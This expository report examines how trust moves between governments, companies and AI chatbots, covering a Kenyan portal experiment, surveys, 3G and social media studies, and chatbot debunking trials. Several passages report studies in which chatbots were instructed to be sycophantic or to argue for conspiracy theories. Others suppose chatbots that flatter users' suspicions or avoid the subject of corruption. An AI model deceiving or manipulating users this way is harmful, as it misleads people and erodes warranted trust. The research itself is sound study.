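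The effects were larger among people who already distrusted the county. The table compares each group with similar people who read only the county's name. "Unclear" marks differences that could easily be due to chance.

| Whom people trusted beforehand | Number | Trust in county, Safaricom named alone | Trust in county, both named | Willingness to use, Safaricom named alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
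| Both | 9,198 | 0.00 (unclear) | +0.03 | +0.05 |
| Safaricom only | 1,330 | −0.15 | −0.05 (unclear) | +0.11 |
| County only | 287 | −0.07 (unclear) | −0.04 (unclear) | −0.22 |
| Neither | 474 | −0.28 | −0.19 | −0.04 (unclear) |

Trust transfer should have appeared among the 1,330 people who trusted only Safaricom, but it did not. Addition appeared among people who trusted both Safaricom and the county, though the gain of 0.03 points was very small. Among people who trusted neither, the partnership lowered trust in the county, so a government can apparently be harmed by working with a distrusted partner.

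"Lowered" here means lower than in the comparison group. Everyone who distrusted the county at the start had answered 1 or 2, so their average was at most 2. Among those who trusted only Safaricom, average trust in the county afterwards was 2.51 for people who read the county's name and about 2.36 for people who read Safaricom's. Both averages are higher than at the start, partly because people who give a low answer once often give a higher one the next time. The experiment therefore shows that the county got less credit when Safaricom's name replaced its own, but not that it lost trust it already had.

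Trust in the county rose from 3.15 to 3.23 across all three groups. Chen and colleagues think hearing about a new digital service may itself raise trust, which would fit studies linking better clinics and parks to trust in government. But every respondent read about the portal, so the study can't show whether trust would have risen anyway when people answered the same question twice.

The sample is a serious limitation. Most respondents joined through other respondents instead of the planned recruitment, more than 90% were under 35, 70% were men and 43% were students. They were also unusually trusting, since 76% trusted the national government, while 45% of Kenyans in a representative survey that year trusted the president. Their high trust probably makes substitution look smaller than it would be in the whole population. Among the 16% of respondents who initially distrusted the county, naming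 Safaricom lowered trust by about 0.18 points. If half the population distrusted its county and reacted the same way, the overall drop would be about 0.09 points instead of 0.02.

The researchers also tested one short message and measured its effect within the same survey, before anyone had used the portal. A resident who pays for parking through it for a year without trouble may come to think better of the county, regardless of whose name is on the screen. Safaricom is also an imperfect stand-in for an independent company, because the Kenyan government owns 35% of it.

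### When a good name carries over

Studies of nonprofits that deliver public services have also found mixed results. In Uganda, according to Chen and colleagues' review, people rated their local government's performance lower after reading that a private body was paying nonprofits to carry out public projects. In Bangladesh, people who learned that the American aid agency USAID was funding health clinics became more confident in their local government. A field study in Uganda found that contact with a nonprofit's health worker programme made no difference to views of the government. The results may differ because people credit the government with attracting foreign money but see it as unnecessary when outsiders run a project.

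The best example of trust transferring to a government comes from Liberia during the Ebola epidemic. Local people took health information door to door, wearing Health Ministry T-shirts on some days and their nonprofits' shirts on others. Trust in the national government was higher where they had visited. In interviews, residents said they trusted the visitors because they would have faced serious consequences for misleading their own neighbours.

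Chen and colleagues suggest that one difference is that Safaricom faced no such penalty, since Kenyans have no obvious way to punish it if their county turns out to be untrustworthy. Another is that Liberians' views of their government were probably unsettled during the epidemic, while Kenyans already had firm opinions about their counties. Kenyans also had reason to be wary of digital services, since auditors could not account for billions of shillings paid through the national eCitizen platform.

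A company that risks nothing by its choice of partners can approve almost all of them. Its approval is then weak evidence that a partner is trustworthy, like that of an undiscriminating adviser in Coleman's scheme. Suppose a claimant puts *p*, the probability that the benefits office is trustworthy, at 0.6. If an AI company would sign a contract with 95% of honest offices and 85% of dishonest ones, the contract should raise *p* only to about 0.63. The company could make its approval stronger evidence by publishing conditions, such as a deadline for correcting wrong decisions, and pulling out when an office breaks them, but few suppliers would want to treat a paying customer that way.

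The type of service may also matter. My County Hub mostly collects money, which gives a county little chance to show that it is useful. Chen and colleagues found hints of trust transfer among people whose most recent dealing with the national government was about student services, where the state gives them something. This came from a follow-up analysis of many small groups, so it is only a hypothesis for another experiment to test.

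### Whether people trust AI more than their government

A government can gain trust through an AI assistant only if people trust the assistant more than the government. The widely repeated claim that they do comes from the Collective Intelligence Project's *Global Dialogues*, a series of surveys meant to bring public opinion into AI development. The project recruits participants through Prolific, an online panel, and has them discuss the issues in sessions of 15 to 60 minutes. The 2025 rounds that asked about trust each had around 1,000 people from dozens of countries.

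The Collective Intelligence Project's *A global snapshot of trust and AI* describes how far participants trusted AI chatbots to act in their best interests and AI companies to do what is right. Zarinah Agnew, the project's research director, reports that 56.6% trusted chatbots and 15.5% distrusted them, while 34.6% trusted AI companies and 36.9% distrusted them. Chatbots ranked above faith and community leaders, whom 44.2% trusted, and below only family doctors and public research institutions. Tech and Social Cohesion's *More people trust chatbots than elected leaders* reports that 58% trusted chatbots and 28% trusted elected officials in the May round.

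The Collective Intelligence Project's *How the World Lives with AI* says that 58% of people trust chatbots more than their elected representatives, based on 58% trusting chatbots and 28% trusting representatives. That doesn't follow, because the share who trust chatbots but not representatives could be anywhere from 30% to 58%, depending on how many people trust both.

The Collective Intelligence Project's *People are relying on AI for emotional support* suggests that institutional trust may be moving from democratic systems to algorithms on a historic scale. The surveys compare the two levels of trust at a single point in time, so they don't show that trust moved from one to the other. Trust in parliaments was also falling long before people used chatbots.

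Ipsos (2026), a much larger survey, also found more trust in chatbots than in politicians, but less enthusiasm for chatbots. It asked people in 31 countries which professions they found trustworthy, and included AI chatbots for the first time. On average, 23% called chatbots trustworthy and 40% called them untrustworthy. Politicians came last at 13%. In both surveys, people were roughly twice as likely to trust chatbots as politicians, but this reflects low trust in politicians at least as much as trust in chatbots.

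Ipsos contradicts the Global Dialogues on the makers of AI, finding that 31% of people called tech entrepreneurs trustworthy, a larger share than said so of chatbots. The two surveys may not have asked about quite the same people, since "tech entrepreneurs" can suggest a local founder as easily as the head of a giant company. In the United States, where many of the best-known tech entrepreneurs live, only 22% found them trustworthy and 38% found them untrustworthy. British polling is closer to the Global Dialogues. *New YouGov polls find Brits really don't like — or trust — AI companies* (Hale, 2026) reports that three in five Britons are not fans of the AI giants.

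People can also trust an AI system's judgment without wanting it in charge. In the Global Dialogues, 37% or 38% of people agreed that AI could make better decisions on their behalf than their government representatives. But CleanTechnica's *Study Suggests People Trust AI More That Government And Social Media* reports that, in the same project, only 3.7% would let an AI system make the actual choice. Almost half would want its help with local matters such as taxes, permits and licences. In Coleman's terms, people seem ready to accept AI as an adviser, which is roughly the role official chatbots have now.

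### Why the surveys disagree

Survey results on trust in AI differ partly because the questions measure different things. *How Far Do Capability Cues Travel?* (Mao, Shi and colleagues, 2026) separates trust into judgments of ability, integrity and benevolence (whether the assistant has the user's interests at heart). Someone can think a chatbot knows the tax rules well and still suspect that it serves its maker. In *Large Language Models in the UK* (Enock and Margetts, 2026), 63% to 70% of British adults trusted chatbots at least somewhat to be accurate about public services, elections, climate change, health and law. That is mostly a judgment of ability, while the Global Dialogues question about best interests is closer to benevolence. The word "trustworthy" in the Ipsos survey could mean either.

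The answer options also affect the results. Enock and Margetts offered four, from "not at all" to "very much", with no neutral one, so lukewarm respondents had to lean one way. In the Ipsos survey, 37% called chatbots neither trustworthy nor untrustworthy. If those people had been made to choose and had split evenly, the share calling chatbots trustworthy would have risen from 23% to about 42%.

Surveys also differ in how many of their respondents have used chatbots. Of the 2,002 adults whom Enock and Margetts recruited through Prolific in December 2025, 92.7% had used one, compared with 58% in a 2026 Ipsos study for the BBC. If 70% of users and 20% of non-users trusted chatbots, the first sample would put trust at 66% and the second at 49%, only because the first contains more users. The Global Dialogues also used Prolific, so their trust figures are probably too high for the same reason.

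The mix of countries has a similar effect. Melbourne Business School's *Key findings on public attitudes towards AI*, which summarizes a survey of 47 countries, reports that people in emerging economies trust AI more than people in advanced ones. In the Ipsos survey, the nine countries where a majority called chatbots untrustworthy were all English-speaking or European. A global average therefore depends heavily on which countries it includes and is a poor guide to what would happen in any one of them.

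Despite these differences, people generally trust doctors and experts more than chatbots, and chatbots more than politicians. The comparison with politicians is less useful for public services, because citizens usually encounter an official chatbot when dealing with an agency, and agencies are often more popular than politicians. The British respondents trusted chatbots less than experts, online search, and friends and family on most topics. If people in a country already trust its tax office, their trust in an AI company can add little to that.

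An AI company could be an even worse partner than Safaricom. Only 7% of the Kenyan respondents distrusted Safaricom, whereas 37% of people in the Global Dialogues distrusted AI companies. In Kenya, people who distrusted both partners thought less of the county when they read about the partnership. A government that advertises its AI supplier may reach far more people who distrust both partners. Leaving the supplier's name off the screen might keep them from thinking less of the government, but it would also withhold information that claimants have good reason to want.

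In a 2024 survey that Chen and colleagues cite, people in 19 of 21 countries trusted public-private partnerships more than government to use AI safely. But the survey measured trust in the partnerships, and the Kenyan experiment found that a government can take part in one without gaining any trust itself.

### From the government to the AI

Trust may travel more easily in the opposite direction, from an institution to the AI system it uses or regulates. *Institutional Trust and the Domestic AI Advantage* (Huang, Jia and Pan, 2026) reports a survey of 405 people in mainland China, conducted between February and April 2025. All had recently used both a Chinese AI product and a foreign one. They rated DeepSeek, a Chinese assistant, and OpenAI's ChatGPT from 1 to 5 on cognitive trust, meaning confidence that the assistant is competent and reliable. They also rated both on affective trust, an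 emotional kind that includes being willing to share feelings with the assistant and expecting its support.

DeepSeek scored slightly higher than ChatGPT on cognitive trust (3.58 against 3.50) and clearly higher on affective trust (3.44 against 3.18). Its lead was larger among people with more trust in the Chinese government and its handling of AI. The gap in affective trust was 0.09 among people with low institutional trust (3.20 against 3.11) and 0.43 among people with high institutional trust (3.68 against 3.25). The gap in cognitive trust rose from almost nothing to 0.19 between the same groups.

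Huang and colleagues explain this with the image of a prism. People who trust the state see its controls on domestic AI as protection, while people who distrust it may see the same controls as a limit on what the assistant can say. This is plausible, but a single survey cannot show that trust in the government came first. National pride could raise both trust in the government and warmth toward a Chinese product. The questionnaire also asked about the Communist Party, and respondents who thought it wise to praise the Party may have thought it wise to praise DeepSeek too. The sample was mostly young, and people who use ChatGPT in China despite the restrictions are unusual.

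Trust in DeepSeek and ChatGPT both rose with institutional trust, by 0.48 and 0.14 points respectively on the affective scale. People who trust their government may simply be more trusting in general, so only the difference between the two increases suggests something specific to domestic AI.

Other evidence that trust in people or institutions carries over to AI is mixed. Huang and colleagues cite a Chinese study in which trust in government made people less averse to chatbots in public services. Alishani and Homburg found no such link in Estonia, perhaps because people accustomed to digital services do not need to rely on the state's reputation. Chen and colleagues cite an experiment in which learners found an AI instructor more trustworthy after a human had introduced it.

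If trust flows this way, the countries that most need to rebuild trust will benefit least from official chatbots. A trusted government can get people to try its assistant and may then earn more credit through good service. A distrusted government can attract users by putting a popular company's name first, as in Kenya, but the company gets some of the credit. Chen and colleagues warn officials against this because it favours quick uptake over the slower work of earning trust.

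### From one assistant to the rest

If trust in one assistant affects trust in AI in general, one agency's chatbot failure could damage trust in other agencies' chatbots. The evidence on whether this happens is indirect. The Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and news report 2025* (2025), based on a survey in several countries, found that trust was concentrated on the major brands, with ChatGPT ahead of the others. This suggests that people do not trust all AI products equally, though they may trust some less only because they have not heard of them.

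The Chinese survey gives a better estimate because the same people rated two assistants. The averages and test statistics that Huang and colleagues published imply a correlation of about 0.44 between a person's cognitive trust in DeepSeek and in ChatGPT, and about 0.34 for affective trust (0 would mean no relationship and 1 a perfect one). People who trust one assistant are somewhat more likely to trust the other. Part of this link probably comes from respondents who give high or low ratings whatever the question, which would mean that less trust carries over from one assistant to the other than these correlations suggest.

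Even within a single assistant, a good impression of one quality may not extend to others. Mao and colleagues showed 270 American Reddit users an AI assistant next to a post and its comments. Some saw it perform one function and others saw three, such as summarizing and fact-checking. Those who saw three considered it more versatile, but they did not reliably judge it more intelligent, honest or caring. The encounter was brief, and months of daily use could have a stronger effect.

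Bad impressions may spread further than good ones, since one failure can teach people about a weakness that all chatbots share. Hearing that GOV.UK Chat is 90% accurate teaches people mainly about that service, but hearing that New York's chatbot advised employers to break the law also teaches them that fluent answers can be wrong, which applies to chatbots in any city.

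## What the internet and social media did to trust

The internet is another common explanation for the fall in trust, and a precedent for general assistants that people consult about everything. Going online could lower trust in two ways. Online media may expose real failings, such as a minister's hidden wealth, and bring people's estimates of *p*, the probability that someone proves trustworthy, closer to the truth. They may also spread falsehood and hostility, which push those estimates below what officials or strangers deserve. Only the first kind of distrust is warranted, but opinion polls don't distinguish between the two.

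### Confidence in government and the arrival of 3G

The best evidence on trust in government comes from the spread of 3G, the first mobile networks that let people browse freely and watch videos on their phones. *3G Internet and Confidence in Government* (Guriev, Melnikov and Zhuravskaya, 2019) combines maps of 3G coverage with Gallup polls of 840,537 people in 116 countries between 2008 and 2017. Gallup asked whether people had confidence in the national government, the courts and the honesty of elections, and whether corruption was widespread in government.

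To avoid comparing smartphone users with non-users, Guriev and colleagues used the fact that 3G reached some regions earlier than others. Suppose confidence falls from 55% to 48% in a region that gains 3G, and from 50% to 49% over the same years in one that does not. The second region shows what would probably have happened anyway, so the estimated effect of 3G is a fall of 6 points. The full model is

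confidence = *γ* × coverage + region effect + year effect + other factors

where coverage is the share of a region's population within reach of a 3G signal. As in the panel studies, the region and year effects remove lasting differences and shared shocks.

The estimate of *γ* was −0.063, so going from no coverage to full coverage lowered confidence in the national government by 6.3 percentage points. Coverage in the average region rose by 39 points over the decade, so the typical loss was 0.39 × 6.3, or about 2.5 points, from an average of 51%. The share of people who thought their government corrupt rose by 1.4 points, from an average of 77%. Confidence fell by 3.5 points in rural areas.

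Two findings suggest that phone companies were not simply expanding where governments were already losing support. When regions of the same country were compared, coverage in the following year did not predict approval in the current one. In 452 regions, coverage jumped by more than 50 points within a year, and approval there had not been declining before the jump but fell just after it.

Guriev and colleagues also predicted coverage from the frequency of lightning strikes, which damage phone equipment and so slow the rollout, especially in poorer countries. In those countries, this method gave an estimated effect about 2.5 times as large as the ordinary comparison did. The larger estimate may apply mainly to places where lightning delays construction, and residents of those places may have known less about their governments to begin with.

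Older 2G networks, which carried calls and texts but hardly any internet, did not reduce approval, so the cause seems to be online content rather than phones. 3G did not change confidence in the local police, which Guriev and colleagues expected because people can see for themselves how the local police behave. The result also fits the pooled surveys, in which trust in governments fell while trust in the police rose. But 3G can explain only part of that pattern, since trust in political parties had already dropped steeply in the 1990s.

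### Exposure or falsehood

In countries that censored the internet, 3G brought more people online but did not change approval of the government. 3G lowered approval most where governments controlled newspapers and television but not the internet, presumably because phones became the main source of independent news. Some people in censored countries may have hidden a loss of confidence from the interviewer, but the result still suggests that what people read online matters more than being online.

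The effect also depended on how corrupt the government was. Guriev and colleagues ranked 104 countries by the share of the Economist Intelligence Unit's investor reports on each country that concerned corruption. In the eight least corrupt countries (Denmark, Germany, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sweden, Switzerland and the United Kingdom), 3G raised approval. The gain persisted when they added the next five countries but disappeared when they added the United States, which ranked 14th.

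This pattern is what one would expect if people were learning something true. A Dane who reads about scandals abroad, for example, may conclude that Danish officials are better than they had seemed. Lies alone would explain the pattern less well, because people can lie about any government, though lies may be less convincing where officials are mostly honest.

Corruption scandals provide a more direct test. Where 3G covered a whole region, a typical increase in reported corruption (one standard deviation) lowered the share of people who thought their government was clean by 2.9 percentage points. Without 3G, the same increase lowered it by 0.4 points, which could easily be chance. The Panama Papers, millions of leaked documents about offshore companies published in 2016, show a similar pattern. In countries with more such companies per head, living within reach of 3G made a bigger difference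 to whether people thought their government was corrupt.

Exposure of corruption therefore explains part of the fall in trust. False news may explain some of it too, but Guriev and colleagues lacked the data to test this systematically. In the more corrupt countries, 3G made people think worse of their government even in years when the investor reports mentioned no corruption. The researchers suggest that the reports missed many cases, but rumours could produce the same result.

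In 33 European democracies, a decade of 3G expansion reduced the governing party's vote share by 4.7 points in an average region. Right-wing populists gained 4.6 points and left-wing populists 3.6, while other opposition parties gained nothing. Voters who had just learned that their government was corrupt could have turned to the Greens or any other honest alternative. Their shift only to populists suggests that something besides information influenced them.

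### Paying people to log off

Experiments can isolate the effect of a single platform, but only over a short period. Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2024), in *The effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 election*, recruited 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users who spent more than 15 minutes a day on the platform. They paid a randomly chosen 27% of them $150 to stay off it for the six weeks before the American presidential election. The rest received $25 to stay off for one week, so the comparison measures the effect of about five extra weeks away.

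The main measure of trust was an index of perceived election legitimacy. It combined agreement with six statements, including that officials conduct elections without fraud and that all adult citizens have an equal opportunity to vote. Leaving either platform had no significant effect on the index, and the results rule out a change of more than 0.04 standard deviations, or about 2 percentage points on a yes-or-no question that splits people evenly. Leaving also had no significant effect on agreement with the fraud statement alone, even though many claims of fraud were circulating on social media.

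People who left Facebook came to trust political information on Facebook slightly less (by 0.04 standard deviations), and the same happened with Instagram, but their trust in other news sources did not change. Allcott and colleagues suggest that time away made people more aware of how much poor information they had been seeing. If so, they had been trusting the platforms a little too much.

Leaving Facebook also made people worse at telling which recent news events had happened. It may have made them slightly better at recognizing false stories, such as the claim that millions of fraudulent ballots had been cast, but that gain was not statistically significant after adjustment for the number of outcomes tested. Facebook seems to have both informed and misled people, which may be one reason the net effect on trust in elections was so small.

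An earlier experiment with 2,897 people, which Allcott and other economists published in 2020, found that leaving Facebook before the 2018 midterm elections reduced polarization of opinions on political issues by 0.10 standard deviations. The experiment around the 2020 presidential election found no such effect, perhaps because people encounter politics everywhere during a presidential election. *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram* reports that removing political adverts from people's feeds for six weeks before the 2020 election also had no detectable effect on how legitimate they thought the election was.

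These results are compatible with the 3G study. The 2020 experiment could easily have detected a loss as large as the 6.3 points from full 3G coverage, which is about 0.13 standard deviations, but logging off for a few weeks does not undo years of online news. The participants' friends, newspapers and politicians were all still on Facebook, and people who left it spent about eight more minutes a day on other social apps. The participants were also a small minority of the 10.6 million people whom Meta, Facebook's owner, had invited.

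### Hundreds of other studies

Most research on online media and trust is correlational. *A systematic review of worldwide causal and correlational evidence on digital media* (Lorenz-Spreen, Oswald and colleagues, 2022) examined 496 articles, of which only 24 could support causal conclusions. The large majority of results on trust linked greater use of digital media to lower trust, mostly in governments, politics and the media. In one of the causal studies, researchers set Americans' web browsers to open partisan news sites by default, which caused a lasting loss of trust in mainstream media.

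The review classed each result as good or bad for democracy, and it generally counted a fall in trust as bad. That is reasonable when people lose trust because of lies. But when they lose trust because they have learned that their government takes bribes, the fall may be good for democracy. The review partly allowed for this by leaving the interpretation open in authoritarian countries. Corruption exists in democracies too, however, so the review's count of harmful results cannot be read as a count of unwarranted distrust.

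According to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *The evidence is piling up*, three other researchers repeated the review in 2025 with studies published up to March 2024 and found the same pattern. This makes it unlikely that the original team made a mistake in collecting or classifying the studies. It adds less evidence of cause and effect, because most of the studies are correlational. Lisa Oswald, who led the original review with Philipp Lorenz-Spreen, says that researchers still need to find out "What causes what?"

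### Trust in strangers

There is much less evidence on generalized trust, or trust in people in general. None of the 2020 experiment's eight main outcomes measured it. The closest was how warmly people felt toward the other party's supporters, politicians and members compared with those of their own party, and this did not change significantly. Lorenz-Spreen and colleagues report harmful effects of social media on trust in strangers, but they cite only one causal study that found this, and another that found no effect from broadband.

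The evidence on social media and trust is fragile. *Online social networks and trust* (Sabatini and Sarracino, 2015) analyses Italian surveys from 2010 and 2011. People who used sites such as Facebook and Twitter were more likely than others to say that most people can be trusted, but slightly less likely to expect a stranger to return a lost wallet. Because trusting people may be readier to join such sites, the paper also predicts who would use them from each region's broadband coverage in 2008. With this method, the estimated effect was negative on every measure, including trust in neighbours and the police.

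That reversal depends on the assumption that regional broadband coverage affects trust only through social media. This is a strong assumption in Italy, where regions differ greatly in wealth and institutions. The analysis adjusts for regional income but not for the quality of local government. The negative effect is possible, but a result that changes sign with the method is weak evidence for it.

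If social media lowers trust in strangers, hostility is a more likely reason than isolation. In *E-participation*, Sabatini and Sarracino (2014) found that social media users met other people face to face more often but trusted strangers less, and they suspect that hate speech is responsible. This counts against a simple version of Putnam's explanation, in which screens lower trust by keeping people at home.

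British evidence gives Putnam more support. Geraci, Nardotto and colleagues (2022), in *Broadband Internet and social capital*, followed the same people from before broadband until 2017. They relied on differences in internet speed that were an accident of where engineers had placed local telephone exchanges in the 1930s. Speed falls quickly with distance along a copper wire, so families near an exchange got fast internet while families a few kilometres away did not.

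Once broadband had spread in Britain, people living 1.8 kilometres closer to an exchange were 4.7% less likely to take part in civic organizations. Because 28% of people took part, this amounts to little more than one person in a hundred. Participation fell most in voluntary, environmental and scouting groups, while contact with friends did not change. A similar study in eastern Germany found no significant loss. Geraci and colleagues point out that Germans used the internet more for community affairs and keeping in touch, while the British used it more for shopping and entertainment.

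A drop of about one point in participation should have little effect on trust in strangers, because trusting Americans are only slightly more likely than others to attend community meetings. The effect of lost confidence in institutions should also be small. At the rate found in the Danish and Chilean panels, the 2.5-point loss of confidence from 3G would lower trust in strangers by less than one point.

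National trends are also consistent with at most modest harm. Trust in strangers rose in Canada, Germany and the United Kingdom as social media arrived, and in the United States it began falling decades before that. These national averages combine the effects of everything online, including features such as marketplace ratings that are meant to help strangers trust one another.

### How far chatbots resemble social media

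Experiments with chatbots are a better guide to their effects than any analogy, but comparing chatbots with social media helps predict which effects of social media will carry over. Private companies control both, and both adapt what they show to each user. But a chatbot's answer usually has no public audience, and chatbots do not rank strangers' posts by how much attention they attract.

Private control matters even more with chatbots. Lorenz-Spreen and colleagues observe that social media companies typically govern how content flows rather than create it, whereas a chatbot company's system writes the answer itself. In the 3G study, confidence in government held up where the state censored the internet. If companies, on their own initiative or under pressure, made their chatbots avoid the subject of official corruption, confidence would probably hold up too, but it would be unwarranted.

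Chatbots can also tailor information more closely than social media feeds do. A feed chooses among posts that other people can see, while a chatbot can write an answer for one person, so two neighbours who ask about the same mayor may get different accounts and never find out.

Chatbot users talk without an audience, so they meet no insults from strangers. If hostility is what makes social media users distrust other people, chatbots should cause less of that distrust. But a discovery needs an audience to become a scandal. Guriev and colleagues describe a YouTube documentary about the wealth of Russia's then prime minister, Dmitry Medvedev, which seems to have reached even people with no internet access. One person can learn about a corrupt official from a chatbot, but others will hear of it only if that person tells them. False answers are also harder to catch in private, because no other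 reader can reply with a correction.

Chatbots' lack of engagement ranking may matter less than critics of social media would expect. Tech Policy Press' *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* lists an experiment in which reshared posts spread political news more widely but did not detectably affect people's beliefs. Chatbot companies also have reasons to keep people coming back, and a chatbot could do that without ranking anything, by flattering users' suspicions about the government.

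The difference between consulting a private AI adviser and reading a public forum is already blurring. Mao and colleagues, for example, tested an assistant that appears beside Reddit posts. If such an assistant corrects false claims accurately, it could reduce unwarranted distrust of officials and strangers, but if it repeats them, readers may mistake a rumour for a checked fact.

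## Chatbots as a source of public information

Americans are using chatbots more often, though many doubt the answers. AP-NORC found that the share of adults who use a chatbot every day rose from 6% in 2024 to 11% in 2026, while daily use of AI-powered search results rose from 7% to 15%. About half have little or no confidence that the information from these tools is reliable and factual. About a third (34%) expect AI to make it harder to know what is true about the government, and 22% expect it to make this easier.

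News is still a minor use of chatbots. According to the Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026), the share of people who get news from a chatbot each week rose from 7% to 10% in a year, but only 1% call chatbots their main source of news. Most of the growth came from Asia, Africa, Latin America, and southern and eastern Europe. Press Gazette reports that use is not rising in the United Kingdom or the United States. Only 20% of people trust news from chatbots, while 37% trust most news most of the time, which the University of Oxford reports is the lowest figure since the surveys began in 2015.

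Among people who use chatbots, 44% trust the news they get from them, compared with 17% of people who don't use them. Using chatbots may have increased their trust, but people who already trusted chatbots may also have been more likely to start using them. The same could be true of government websites. The Reuters Institute found that trust and use are more closely linked for chatbots than for social media, where people often come across news by accident.

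A third of people who use chatbots for news have asked one to judge how reliable a news source is. This use ranks high in Hong Kong and Turkey, where the press is less free, and in Hungary and Romania, where trust in news is low. A chatbot used this way is an adviser in Coleman's sense.

Most political questions are more mundane. *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* (Zu, 2026) analysed 4.3 million conversations that users had agreed to release or had shared publicly, and found political content in 3.9% of them. It defined political content broadly, including questions about how a benefit works and requests to draft a complaint to an agency. Users asked for information, drafts and help with documents far more often than they stated opinions. The conversations are not a representative sample, but they suggest that chatbots will most often affect trust in institutions through their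 answers to practical questions.

### Chatbots against internet search

*Conversational AI Increases Political Knowledge as Effectively as Self-Directed Internet Search* is the most direct test of how chatbots affect political knowledge. Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues (2025) first surveyed 2,499 British voters just after the July 2024 election. About a third of chatbot users, or 13% of all eligible voters, had asked a chatbot about current affairs or politics in the previous four weeks. A differently worded question in the same survey gave 9%.

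They then ran randomized trials with 2,858 British residents. In the main trial, 584 people researched political issues with a chatbot (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 or Mistral) and 563 used a search engine. The issues were climate change, immigration, criminal justice and COVID-19. Each person researched two of them, and the other two served as a comparison. Participants rated their agreement with true and false statements on a seven-point scale before and after doing the research.

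Chatbot users' agreement with true statements rose by 0.13 points and their agreement with false ones fell by 0.18, compared with 0.08 and 0.10 for search users. Chatbot users therefore improved slightly more, but the difference could easily be chance. In the statistical model, researching a topic improved people's ability to tell true from false by 0.26 units (95% interval 0.19 to 0.32), and using a chatbot instead of a search engine added 0.02 (−0.09 to 0.13).

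That is weaker evidence of equality than the title suggests. Luettgau and colleagues decided in advance that a difference smaller than 0.05 would be negligible, but their interval extends well beyond that on both sides. The chatbots could have been worse than search by a third of the total benefit of doing research, or better by half of it. The trial does make it unlikely that chatbots left people much worse informed than search did.

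The result for trust was similar. Participants said how much they trusted and distrusted politicians, mainstream media, experts, the internet and AI systems to be truthful about each issue. Neither doing research nor the choice of tool made a clear difference to these answers. The estimated difference between chatbots and search was 0.026, with an interval from −0.08 to 0.14. Because the model pooled the answers about all five, a loss of trust in politicians could have cancelled out a gain in trust in AI. The research also took less than 20 minutes, which is very little time to change someone's view of an institution.

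In a further trial, Luettgau and colleagues instructed one version of GPT-4o to be "as sycophantic as possible", deferring to the user's existing beliefs, and another to argue for a randomly chosen position. Neither changed people's beliefs measurably more or less than the ordinary version did. This is only mildly reassuring, because the persuasive version was told to use accurate information, and a company that wanted to mislead people would not give that instruction.

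Some of the test statements were also poor. The researchers counted as true a statement that renewables provide 50% of Britain's energy, but renewables actually provide about half of its electricity. Someone who learned the correct fact from a chatbot would have lost marks. Mistakes like this add noise to both groups' scores and make a real difference harder to see. The chatbots in the trial could not search the web, but current ones can, and many search engines now put an AI summary above their results, so the two tools have become more alike.

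### Talking people out of conspiracy theories

Most people in that trial had no strong views to overturn. Conspiracy theories are a harder case. They also bear more directly on trust, because they usually accuse an institution of something, such as staging an attack or hiding a vaccine's harms. Someone who stops believing a false accusation has one less reason to distrust the institution.

Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, asked Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and explain why. Participants rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100, then discussed it with GPT-4 Turbo, which was instructed to change their minds. The three-round conversations lasted 8.4 minutes on average. A comparison group talked to the chatbot about something else. Belief in the chosen theory fell by about 20%, and the effect was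 still there two months later. Belief in unrelated conspiracy theories fell too.

The journal *Science* later warned readers that the researchers behind the study had applied their screening rules inconsistently and that a coding error had added stray rows to the public dataset (Phelan, *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*). In September 2026 the researchers released corrected data covering 2,044 believers, which showed the same reduction of about 20%. The political scientist Brendan Nyhan told Retraction Watch that he and his students had reproduced the result in two independent experiments (*Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*). The finding seems sound, though later effects have been smaller. The two original experiments gave effects of 0.79 and 1.15 standard deviations, while the average across nine trials is 0.45, according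 to a review cited by Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*.

Why the conversations work matters for trust. If people simply defer to a machine they think is impartial, the effect would disappear once they learned that a company or government had an agenda. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026), in *Just the Facts*, tested this with 2,193 Americans by removing one possible cause at a time. They told some participants beforehand that the AI would try to change their minds, and presented the exchange to others as a debate. They also halved the length of the replies, told the AI to inform rather than persuade, and replaced the conversation with a single tailored message. The effect survived all of these changes and shrank substantially only when the AI was told to persuade without facts or arguments.

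In *Dialogues with Large Language Models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025) told some of their 955 participants that the AI they were talking to was a human expert. PsyPost reports that belief fell by about 12 points on average whether people thought the speaker was a human or an AI. So people did not need to trust AI to change their minds, but they did need an answer to their own reasons for believing. Few human debunkers know enough to give one on any topic that comes up. O'Neill wanted something similar from institutions, evidence that laypeople can use.

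But evidence that sounds convincing can be false. *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports that an AI could raise belief in conspiracy theories by arguing for them, as well as lower it by arguing against them. Participants it had misled also came to trust AI more, although it deserved less trust. Telling the model to use only accurate information greatly reduced its ability to mislead. True claims therefore have an advantage when the developer requires accuracy, but users cannot easily tell whether the developer does.

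### Does trust in the institution follow?

Someone can stop believing a conspiracy theory about officials without thinking better of them. For example, a man who stops believing that the government staged an attack may decide instead that it was too incompetent to prevent it.

Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026) come closest to testing this in *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*. They recruited people who held conspiratorial views about the attempt to assassinate Donald Trump in July 2024 or the killing of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025, within days of each event. Some discussed their theory with an AI that tried to refute it, some read a list of known facts, and some talked to an AI about something unrelated. The table gives the effect of the debunking conversation in points on a scale from 0 to 100. "Unclear" marks differences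 that could easily be due to chance.

| Outcome | Compared with | Trump shooting | Kirk killing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief in own theory | Unrelated conversation | −7.0 | −7.5 |
| Belief in own theory | List of facts | −5.6 | −6.5 |
| Trust in the official explanation | Unrelated conversation | +2.4 (unclear) | +5.1 |
| Trust in the official explanation | List of facts | −0.1 (unclear) | +2.2 (unclear) |

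The conversation was clearly better than a list of facts at weakening the theory, but not clearly better at raising trust in the official account. After the Trump shooting there was hardly any official account, since investigators knew almost nothing about the gunman's motives. After Kirk's killing they knew more, and trust rose. A chatbot can pass on an institution's evidence, but it cannot replace evidence the institution has not yet produced.

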